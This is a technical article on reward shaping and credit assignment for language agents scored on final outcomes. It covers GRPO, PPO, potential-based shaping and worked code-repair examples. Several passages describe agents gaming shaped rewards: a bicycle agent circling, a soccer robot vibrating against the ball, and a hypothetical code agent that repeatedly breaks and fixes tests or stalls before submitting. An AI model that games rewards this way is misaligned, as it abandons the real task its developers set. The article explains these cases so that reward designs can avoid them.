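# Reward shaping and credit assignment for language agents scored on final outcomes

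## How language agents are trained on final outcomes

A language agent is a large language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a search, editing a file or clicking a button, and using each result to choose the next action. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Often the only score comes at the end, when a test suite passes or fails or a checker compares the final answer with a reference. This score is easy to compute but provides little information about the dozens of decisions that came before it.

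Research on reward shaping and credit assignment addresses that shortage. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to the final score, and one form of it, potential-based shaping, does so without changing which behaviour is best. Credit assignment means working out how much each decision contributed to the outcome. This problem is decades older than language models. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) cites Marvin Minsky's 1961 work for it and attributes the difficulty to the long delay between actions and their effect on reward.

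### Turns, episodes and the final reward

A turn is one response from the agent, including any tool call, and the environment's reply. The environment is whatever replies to the agent, such as a command line, a website or a human user. An episode is the whole sequence of turns from the task prompt to the end of the attempt. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes an episode as alternating observations and outputs, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, where o₀ is the task prompt and each later observation is the environment's reply to the previous output.

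In reinforcement learning, the state, sₜ, is all the information at step t that bears on what can happen next. For a language agent, the history of the episode so far is usually used as the state, although the agent can't observe all of the true state. The policy, π, is the model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action in every state. An action here is a string of tokens (word fragments), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To make a turn more likely, a training algorithm therefore raises the probabilities of the tokens the agent wrote in it. It uses the environment's tokens only as context.

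The outcome reward, R, is the single score given at the end of an episode. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization*, for instance, the last token of the episode receives R and every earlier token receives zero. The return from a given turn is the sum of all rewards from that turn onward. A discount factor γ below 1 shrinks each reward by that factor for every step of delay. When R is the only reward and γ equals 1, the return from every turn is R.

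Suppose a code-repair agent reads the failing test in its first turn, opens an irrelevant file in its second, finds the bug in its third, edits the code in its fourth, and submits in its fifth. The tests pass, so R = 1. The developers run the same task three more times, and those episodes score 0, 0 and 1. Anyone reading the log of the first episode can see that the third turn mattered and the second did not, but the training algorithm has only the four scores.

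### From a score to an update

Most current methods are policy-gradient methods. They estimate in which direction to move the model's parameters θ so that the expected return rises. In its general form the estimate is

gradient = E[ Σₜ Âₜ · ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The term ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more probable in state sₜ. The weight Âₜ sets how far to move in that direction, and a negative weight makes the action less probable. The sum is over the steps of an episode, and E is the average over many episodes. Credit assignment depends entirely on the choice of Âₜ.

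The simplest weight for each action is the total reward of the episode. This gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate is noisy because each action's weight also reflects the effects of all the other actions. Subtracting a baseline from the total reward reduces the noise. The baseline can depend on the state and still leave the expected gradient unchanged, as long as it doesn't depend on the action. This is because the probabilities of all actions in a state add up to 1, so raising some lowers others, and a constant added to every action's weight cancels out on average.

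A natural baseline is the value V(s), the policy's expected return from state s. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus this value, so it measures how much better the action is than expected from that state. In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage as the weight gives almost the lowest variance possible. The true advantage is unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate it, often with a critic, a second learned model that predicts the return from a given state.

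Generalized advantage estimation is the standard way to combine the critic's predictions with the rewards that actually arrived. It begins with the critic's error at each step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. In words, δₜ is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current one. It is positive when the step left the agent better placed than the critic had expected. The advantage estimate then adds up these errors from the current step to the end of the episode:

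Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The trace parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the first error and depends almost entirely on the critic. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed return minus the critic's prediction for the current state. Together, γ and λ determine how far back from the final reward credit can reach.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, usually takes its advantages from this estimator. Its own contribution is a limit on the size of each update. Let ρₜ be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the episode. PPO maximises the average of

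min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ )

where the clip function holds ρₜ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, so the algorithm has no reason to push it further on the strength of one batch of data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same objective without clipping averaged −0.39, mainly because one of the tasks went very badly. Clipping does nothing about credit assignment, which depends entirely on the quality of Âₜ.

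### Replacing the critic with a group

Training a critic for a language model is expensive and difficult. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that the critic is typically about as large as the model it serves, and that a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to learn values that are accurate at every token. The paper's alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dispenses with the critic. The algorithm samples a group of G attempts at the same task and compares their scores:

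Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in attempt i receives this number as its advantage, and the update then uses PPO's clipping. The group mean is the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard tasks on a common scale.

For the repair task, the mean of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so each token in the two successful episodes gets an advantage of +1 and each token in the two failures gets −1. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 and would give ±0.87 with the same signs. If all four episodes had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing about the task from the group.

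The table below compares the GRPO advantage for the first episode with two estimates that use a critic. The critic's predictions are invented for illustration, and both estimates use γ = 1 and a value of 0 after the episode ends.

| Turn | What the agent does | GRPO advantage | Critic's prediction before the turn | Advantage at λ = 0 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the failing test | +1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
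| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | +1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | Finds the bug | +1 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 4 | Edits the code | +1 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 5 | Submits | +1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

GRPO reinforces the second turn, where the agent opens the wrong file, as strongly as the third, where it finds the bug. With a critic and λ = 0, the third turn is reinforced more strongly, because the critic's prediction rises when the agent finds the bug but doesn't change when it opens the wrong file. At λ = 1, the two turns are reinforced equally again, even with the same critic. A critic therefore helps only if its predictions are good and the estimator relies on them.

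Giving every turn the same signal also does harm in failed episodes. Suppose that one of the two failures also located the bug in its third turn but then botched the edit. That turn gets −1, so the model becomes less likely to repeat a useful step. Zhong and colleagues name both faults as limits of GRPO over long episodes. The errors tend to average out over enough groups, because finding the bug is followed by success more often than opening the wrong file is. The number of groups needed depends a good deal on how many other decisions receive the same signal.

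### How long the episodes are

GRPO proved itself on short attempts. In *DeepSeekMath* each attempt was a single written solution of at most 1,024 tokens, with 64 attempts per question, and training raised the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Agents work at another scale. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives these typical ranges:

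| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic, single answer (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics, single answer (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), simulated online shopping (WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

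Real training runs allow many more turns than the five in the repair example. *FC-SWE* (2026), on software engineering, allows 100 interactions per attempt, and *Long-MDR* (2026), on research agents, raises its limit from 25 tool-using turns to 50 and then 75 as training proceeds. A single execution can be much longer. *QwenGyre* (2026) analyses one in which an agent built a Python library from a written specification. It took 636 requests to the model, divided between a main agent and the sub-agents to which it delegated work. Some of those agents summarised their own history along the way, so the episode was no longer one continuous text.

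As episodes get longer, one number has to serve for more decisions, with nothing in it to tell them apart. The table does not give a multiplier for how much worse the signal gets, so a hundred turns do not necessarily make it a hundred times worse. Zhang warns against any universal rule of that kind, because the noise in the gradient also depends on the baseline and on how the actions in an episode vary together.

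### What sets agents apart from single-answer training

Training an agent differs from training a model on single answers in more than length. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats single-answer training as a one-step decision process in which the model sees a prompt, writes a response, and the episode ends with nothing outside the model intervening. For an agent, the next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the current state and the action, and the agent observes only part of the result.

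An episode's final score depends partly on randomness in the environment. A request to an outside service may time out, a web page may have changed since yesterday, and the same program may give different results on two runs. When one code-repair episode passes and another fails, the cause may be a better edit or an unreliable test, and the final scores alone are not enough to determine which. With only four episodes in a group, a single unlucky failure also shifts the baseline for all of them.

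Assigning blame for a failure is harder when the agent can't see the full state of its environment. The repair agent can learn what a file contains only by opening it, just as it can learn what a database holds only by querying it. If the failing test gave no hint of where the bug was, opening that file on the "wasted" second turn may have been a sensible guess, and penalizing it would teach the agent not to explore. Zhang distinguishes between bad choices made with sufficient information, failures caused by a lack of information, and exploration that was worth attempting even though it found nothing. According to Zhang, most current credit-assignment methods do not make these distinctions.

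Finally, many environments cannot be restored to an earlier state. To measure how promising a half-finished mathematical solution is, a researcher can cut the text at that point, have the model complete it many times, and count the correct answers. This is slightly inexact, since feeding the text back in may not restore the model's internal state perfectly. The same measurement on an agent also requires restoring the environment, including files, databases and login sessions, and every continuation has to run its tools again. This is easier in code repair, where developers can copy the container that holds the repository after the second turn and start twenty continuations from there. But on a live booking site, the first continuation may book the last seat, so the second cannot start from the same state.

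## Deciding whether the final outcome alone is enough

Intermediate rewards take work to design and can teach an agent the wrong thing, so developers should first check whether the final score already provides enough signal. A run may learn slowly because most groups contain only failures and give the algorithm no gradient. It may also learn slowly when many groups have mixed results, because the final score doesn't separate useful turns from useless ones. Extra episodes or easier tasks can fix a lack of successes, but they don't show which turn earned the reward.

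### How many groups give no gradient

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the developers run G independent episodes of it, each scored 1 or 0. All of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Either way the scores are identical and every GRPO advantage is zero, so the share of groups that give no gradient is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a success rate of 5 per cent and 8 episodes per group, the chance that every episode succeeds is negligible, and the chance that every episode fails is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. About 66 per cent of groups therefore provide no training signal, because all their episodes receive the same score. The figure is the same for a task that the agent solves 95 per cent of the time.

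| Success rate | 4 episodes | 8 episodes | 16 episodes | 64 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 13% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Developers need to do this calculation task by task, because putting the average success rate into the formula can understate the share of groups that give no gradient but never overstate it. If an agent solves half of its tasks 10 per cent of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is 5 per cent, but about 72 per cent of groups of eight give no gradient. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, the average is again 5 per cent, but no group gives any gradient.

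PPO compares each score with a critic's prediction, so a failure can still produce a negative advantage when every other episode failed too. But once the critic has learned that the task nearly always fails, its predictions approach zero, and so do the advantages.

### Experiments in which the outcome was enough

An experiment with search agents gives the most direct evidence against adding a reward by default. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions by querying a search engine. The basic reward combined a score for answering correctly with a smaller score for using the required format. The comparison runs added 0.1 when the answer was wrong but the retrieved passages contained the right one. The table shows average accuracy over seven question-answering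 datasets.

| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 | −0.049 |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 | +0.003 |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 | −0.015 |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 | −0.010 |

The researchers also tried weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and performance fell as the weight rose. They argue that an agent that finds the right passage is more likely to answer correctly, so the outcome reward already favours good queries. However, they added the bonus to the episode's single score, so useless searches in an episode received credit along with the useful one. The experiment therefore tests partial credit for failed episodes and provides little evidence about a reward attached to the turn that earned it. Jin and colleagues caution that software engineering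 and other complex tasks may need richer rewards than search does.

The format score did help in five of the six comparisons that started from base models, which have had no training in following instructions. With the smallest model and PPO, it raised average accuracy from 0.303 to 0.389. Outcome rewards can strengthen a useful behaviour only if the agent sometimes produces it, and an agent that can't write a valid search call gets no search results, so it has little chance to learn what a good query is. Jin and colleagues saw a related failure when they started from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for reasoning. It rarely called the search engine early in training, and under GRPO it reached only 0.100, against 0.420 for the general-purpose model of the same size.

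Rewarding the outcome can teach an intermediate skill when the outcome depends on that skill. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for judging whether a whole solution was correct. Its score for locating faulty steps in mathematics rose from 60.3 to 85.2. On transcripts of agents at work, the equivalent score rose less, from 43.7 to 49.1. Their analysis predicts a weaker effect when the outcome depends only loosely on whether the steps are correct.

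### What the theory guarantees

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that, under certain conditions, learning from totals is not fundamentally harder than learning from step-by-step rewards. Their method starts with a fixed set of episodes, each with one total score. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the step rewards add up as closely as possible to the totals. An ordinary learning algorithm can then use those step rewards. Up to a constant, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most

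H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / N )

Here H is the number of steps, N the number of episodes, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data did.

When many episodes reach the same state by different routes, errors in the fitted rewards can't cancel in all of them. Overrating an early step and underrating a late one can leave one episode's total unchanged, but the same endings also follow different beginnings. The number of episodes needed therefore grows with H³, where H is the number of turns, rather than exponentially. For 50 turns, H³ is 125,000. This is an upper limit, so the actual number may be smaller, but it allows for a large practical gap.

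The proof assumes that the data were collected in advance and cover each relevant action in each relevant state, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Coverage is the doubtful assumption for language agents. When the state is the whole text so far, two different histories never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole episodes, which can be exponentially harder.

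The theorem also compares a total reward only with the true per-turn rewards that add up to it. In the code-repair episode those rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so revealing them would add no information beyond the final score. A reward for finding the bug in the third turn would add information about progress, but the theorem does not cover whether that information speeds up learning. Jia and colleagues distinguish their question from reward shaping, which aims to improve exploration while the agent collects new data.

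For agents that collect their own data, whether the final outcome is enough depends on the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose guarantee with outcome scores is worse than that of a comparable step-reward method by roughly a factor of H, the number of steps in an episode. This guarantee requires that a single distribution of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. The outcome can be insufficient even when episodes are short. The paper constructs two-step problems with d features in which step rewards allow learning to a fixed accuracy from about d² episodes, while outcome scores require a number exponential in d.

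### Experiments in which outcome training struggled

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO with a method of the same name, which trains a critic on whole turns. A small GPT-2 model played Twenty Questions, guessing a hidden word from a list of 157. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to bring the average return just above −17, and ArCHer reached that level with fewer than 1,000. The game gave −1 on every turn until the correct guess, so the reward did not arrive only at the end, although Zhang cites the paper as evidence that PPO fails with episode-level rewards. PPO also discarded its old episodes, while ArCHer reused them. In a similar game, ArCHer became unstable when it could draw on only the latest 48 episodes.

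Another baseline in the same paper comes closer to testing equal credit. It imitated the 10 per cent of recent episodes with the highest total reward, treating every turn in those episodes as equally good. This method improved quickly, then stalled, and ArCHer ended with much better results on the four harder tasks. That is some evidence for assigning credit more finely, although imitation also learns nothing from the failed episodes.

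Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a different problem in *RAGEN*, which trained agents on four tasks with at most five turns per episode. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Bandit, a choice between uncertain payoffs, performance improved early and then collapsed. The Bandit agent's reasoning was varied at first but later repeated fixed phrases, a pattern the researchers call the "Echo Trap". On WebShop, the online shopping simulation, training succeeded with both PPO and GRPO.

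Zhang attributes the repetition to noisy episode-level credit. However, Bandit has only one turn, so confusion between turns can't explain the collapse there. PPO also collapsed despite having a critic, though later than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that training amplified shortcuts the model already had. ArCHer's hundredfold gap and RAGEN's repetition each come from a single study, mostly with models of at most 3 billion parameters, and neither shows how often outcome training fails in general.

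*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often training on final outcomes penalises good steps. It counted a search as likely correct if every document the search returned had also appeared in a successful episode for the same question. By that measure, 43.97 per cent of the penalised intermediate steps of a 7-billion-parameter search agent were likely correct.

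Adding step-level signals did not reliably solve the problem. Outcome-only GRPO averaged 49.15 on the paper's measure of answer accuracy, and its training collapsed at step 58 of 205. Four existing methods with step-level signals scored between 47.79 and 52.47, two of them below outcome-only GRPO. LLD, a method designed to prevent collapse, reached 54.70. The paper's own method scored highest, at 56.70. It reduces the penalty on likely correct steps and balances positive against negative advantages. Mistaken penalties and instability therefore both need attention, and rewarding intermediate steps won't necessarily fix either.

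### Whether noise grows in proportion to the number of turns

Despite warning against a universal multiplier, Zhang also estimates that a 100-turn episode has a signal-to-noise ratio roughly 100 times worse than a single-turn one. A short derivation shows when the estimate holds. If every turn receives the same weight, one episode contributes

(R − b) · Σₜ zₜ, where zₜ = ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ)

and b is the average outcome. Each zₜ averages to zero given the history before it, so the terms for different turns are uncorrelated. If the size of R − b also doesn't depend on the actions taken, the variance of the whole estimate is Var(R) multiplied by the sum of the average squared sizes of the zₜ. With equally large terms, 100 turns give 100 times the variance of one turn.

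Even then, the standard deviation of the noise grows only tenfold, but detecting a signal of fixed size, such as the effect of one decisive turn, takes 100 times as many episodes.

The terms are rarely equally large. If the agent picks one of two options with probability q, and a single parameter controls the odds, the term for that choice has an average squared size of q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for an even choice but about 0.01 when the agent picks one option 99 per cent of the time. An episode with 10 even choices and 90 of these near-certain ones has about 14 times the variance of one even choice. In practice, the score also depends on the actions, and its variance changes with the success rate. Developers can measure the noise directly by comparing gradients from separate batches, which is safer than inferring it from the turn count.

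### Cheaper remedies

Running more episodes per task is the simplest remedy. When an agent succeeds in 5 per cent of episodes, raising the group size from 8 to 64 cuts the share of groups without a gradient from 66 to 4 per cent. But at 100,000 tokens per episode, a group of 64 uses 6.4 million tokens on one software task. Zhou and colleagues found that PPO improved stably on Twenty Questions only with at least 1,024 episodes per gradient step.

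Regrouping a fixed budget of episodes helps much less. At a 5 per cent success rate, 640 episodes produce 32 successes on average, however developers divide them, so getting more successes requires more episodes. Groups of 8 give about 27 mixed groups and groups of 64 give nine or ten, and in both cases almost every success falls in a mixed group. Larger groups do make a signal on any given task more likely.

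Starting with easier tasks produces more successes from the same number of episodes. If the success rate rises from 5 to 20 per cent, the share of groups of eight episodes that give no gradient falls to 17 per cent. A code-repair agent could begin with bugs in a named file before it has to search a whole repository. Zhang describes ACPO, a related curriculum for single-answer reasoning that starts with problems where a few steps account for most of the outcome. However, easy tasks may not exercise the skills that hard ones require.

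Dropping groups without a signal saves the computation needed for updates, but not for running the episodes, since developers learn the scores only afterwards. The filter used by Wang and colleagues also drops tasks with little variation in reward. On Frozen Lake, a grid game with random slips, keeping the most variable 75 per cent of tasks delayed PPO's collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50 per cent prevented it. GRPO benefited only modestly. Such a filter excludes tasks that always fail, so if those failures matter, developers should also include easier tasks.

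### A short decision procedure

1. Run the starting agent repeatedly on a sample of tasks and calculate the share of groups without a gradient task by task. Don't conclude too quickly that a task is impossible: no successes in 64 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of about 4.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
2. Read the failures. Repair broken tests and unreliable tools first, and consider a small format reward if the agent can't make valid tool calls.
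3. If the agent sometimes succeeds but most groups give no gradient, try easier tasks, then more episodes, and drop the groups that remain uniform.
4. If performance rises and then falls, check the variation in rewards, the randomness of the agent's outputs and the size of the gradients. Sudden changes in these can indicate instability, which a new reward may not fix.
5. If the important tasks still never succeed, test an intermediate reward against the outcome-only run, taking care that normalisation doesn't magnify trivial differences within all-fail groups. If groups are mixed but learning remains slow and useful turns keep receiving penalties, try dividing the outcome among the turns before inventing a new reward.

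## Adding intermediate rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

An intermediate reward gives the agent something to pursue besides the final score. If the agent can collect more of it by delaying or abandoning the task, training will favour doing so. Researchers ran into this problem in the 1990s and worked out which added rewards can't cause it.

### Agents that collected the bonus and ignored the goal

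Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because part of each circle led towards the goal.

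*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the fault with numbers. Suppose every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the agent gains 1 from the pair and can repeat it forever. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the pair earns −2, the same as without the bonus.

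*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a soccer robot with the same problem. Its designers rewarded it for getting the ball as well as for scoring. The robot earned more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring, so it "vibrated" against the ball and never tried to score. A code-repair agent could do something similar if it earned 0.30 whenever another test passed and lost nothing when a test broke. It would then earn more reward by repeatedly fixing and breaking the same function than by submitting the repair.

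### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general way to balance such gains and losses. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which attaches a number to every state, meant to say how promising that state is. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding F to the original reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever values Φ takes. This is called policy invariance. When γ equals 1, the theorem also requires every policy to eventually reach the end of the episode, which a turn limit guarantees.

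The proof consists of adding up the shaping rewards. Over an episode of N turns, starting in state s₀ and ending in state s_N, their discounted sum is

Σₜ γᵗ · [ γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) ] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in between cancels because it is added when the agent arrives in the state and subtracted when it leaves. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence its starting state.

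The same sum can start from any later state s, where it leaves −Φ(s). Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. With shaping, it becomes

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The Q-value of every action in s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The state's value also falls by Φ(s), so the true advantage of each action, Q minus V, does not change.

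Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, including poor ones. A policy whose shaped return is within 0.05 of the best is therefore also within 0.05 of the best on the original task. In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove the corresponding result for a controller that decides when a language agent should search, check its work, revise or submit. Shaping lowers every controller's expected score by the same constant. A trained language model seldom reaches the best policy, but the constant shift preserves the order of any two policies it might reach, so this result is more useful in practice than one about the best policy alone.

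### The repair episode with shaping rewards

Suppose that in the five-turn repair episode γ is 1 and the potentials before the five turns are 0.20, 0.30, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.90. The potential after the episode ends is 0. The table shows the resulting rewards when the tests pass and the outcome reward of 1 arrives on the last turn.

| Turn | What the agent does | Potential before | Potential after | Shaping reward | Shaping plus outcome | Shaped return from this turn |
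|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the failing test | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Opens an irrelevant file | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| 3 | Finds the bug | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 | +0.35 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Edits the code | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Submits | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

The shaping rewards add up to −0.20, so the return for the whole episode is 0.80 instead of 1. The agent still gains 0.10 on the last turn, because it receives the outcome reward of 1 along with the shaping reward of −0.90. If the tests had failed, it would have received −0.90 on the last turn and −0.20 over the whole episode, so success is still worth exactly 1 more than failure.

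The turn-by-turn rewards differ clearly between the third turn, where the agent finds the bug, and the second, where it opens the wrong file. The returns in the last column are nearly the same for these two turns, at 0.75 and 0.70. Each return is the outcome minus the potential before the turn, so an algorithm that weights each turn by its full return uses the potential only as a baseline. To benefit from the difference in rewards, the algorithm has to give more weight to rewards close to each turn than to those far away.

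Potential-based shaping also can't give a failed episode partial credit in its total reward. An attempt that finds the bug but botches the edit totals −0.20, the same as one that never finds the bug. The retrieval bonus that Jin and colleagues tested on search agents distinguished between failed episodes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A developer who wants some failures to score higher than others is changing the objective and should do so deliberately.

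### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If no potential function can produce a given shaping reward, then adding that reward makes a worse policy score best in at least one task, meaning some combination of transition probabilities and original rewards. The reward may still be harmless in other tasks. The paper's abstract includes the qualification "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", where MDP stands for Markov decision process, the formal model of a task.

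A designer who wants to guarantee, without knowing the task, that intermediate rewards leave the best policy unchanged has to use differences of potentials. For example, an extra 0.1 for passing the tests, which is not a difference of potentials, leaves the best policy unchanged when the outcome reward is 1 for passing them and 0 otherwise. The same bonus could change the best policy in a task where the agent should report that a test is faulty.

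Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible but knows nothing else about how the environment behaves. The result holds for endless tasks with discounting. It also requires that whenever two next states are possible, two different actions could lead to them, so that the agent might be able to control which one it reaches.

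A developer with one particular task can rely on a weaker condition. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) shows that rewards for intermediate steps are safe if every action that maximises their cumulative total also maximises the expected outcome. The paper adds a test based on margins. If every inferior action lowers the expected outcome by at least 0.10, and the new rewards change each action's value by less than 0.05, the best actions remain best. Small bonuses can therefore be harmless, but a bonus that is small on one turn may exceed the margin when the agent collects it on fifty turns. Applying the test requires estimates of the action values, which developers rarely have before training.

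### Zero potential wherever an episode stops

The cancellation leaves one term that the agent's actions can affect, γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the episode's final state. This term goes to zero in an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, but it remains in a finite episode.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. Shaping therefore favours the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10, as practically every discount factor in use does.

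If the developers of the repair agent let the final state keep its potential of 0.90, the shaping rewards add up to 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The agent receives this reward for a patch that looks nearly finished, whether or not the tests pass. Suppose it can choose between two patches. A rough-looking one passes the tests half the time and ends with a potential of 0.30, while a polished one never passes and ends with 0.90.

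| Patch | Chance of passing | Shaped return, final potential kept | Shaped return, final potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough-looking | 50% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Polished | 0% | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Omitting the shaping reward on the last turn has the same effect, because the agent keeps the 0.70 it built up over the first four turns. Grześ had earlier proposed setting that last shaping reward to zero. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the problem then comes from differences in potential between the states just before the endings.

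The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a turn limit. An agent cut off on its hundredth turn in a state with potential 0.90 must still receive −0.90. The same state can keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it.

### The same discount factor in both places

The γ in the shaping reward has to equal the γ the learning algorithm uses to discount returns. If the shaping reward uses a different factor, γ_F, the potentials in the middle of the episode no longer cancel. Each intermediate state then adds (γ_F − γ)Φ(sₜ), discounted for elapsed time, to the return, so the agent gains or loses reward for every turn spent in a promising state. In the repair episode, using 0.9 in the shaping reward and 1 in the return lowers the agent's return by a further 0.205, and a longer route through promising states would lower it more.

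The opposite mismatch, in which the return is discounted but the shaping reward is not, rewards stalling. Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave the discount out in this way. Suppose the return uses γ = 0.9, the repair agent is in the state with potential 0.90, and its code has an 80 per cent chance of passing. Submitting now earns 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10 on average. Running a harmless command that leaves the potential at 0.90 earns 0, so waiting is better. A turn limit hardly helps, since a penalty of 0.90 fifty turns away is discounted to less than 0.005. With the correct factor, each wait earns 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.90 = −0.09, and submitting at once is again the best choice.

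### Potentials that change during training

The original theorem assumes a fixed potential function. Many developers would rather use a learned model that improves as training goes on, and Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe under one condition. The shaping reward must use the potential each state had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

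Here t and t′ are the times of arrival in s and s′. The number added on arrival is then the number subtracted on departure, so the sum cancels as before. The potential function never needs to converge, which Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated using random potentials that kept changing throughout training.

The cancellation fails if the program scores the same state twice and gets different values. Suppose the model rates the state before the repair agent's fourth turn at 0.60 when the agent reaches it, but an updated model rates it at 0.40 when the agent leaves. The third turn still earns +0.35, but the fourth now earns 0.90 − 0.40 = +0.50 instead of +0.30, which adds 0.20 to the episode's total that the last turn never cancels. The simplest safeguard is to score all of an episode's states after it is complete, using one version of the model.

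### Potentials over the whole history

A language agent's state is usually its history, so the potential has to be a function of that history. Wu, Wang and Yao prove that any bounded potential over histories preserves the best actions, as long as the discount factors match and the potential is zero at the end of the episode. The potential can therefore depend on facts missing from the latest tool output, such as whether the agent read the failing test ten turns ago.

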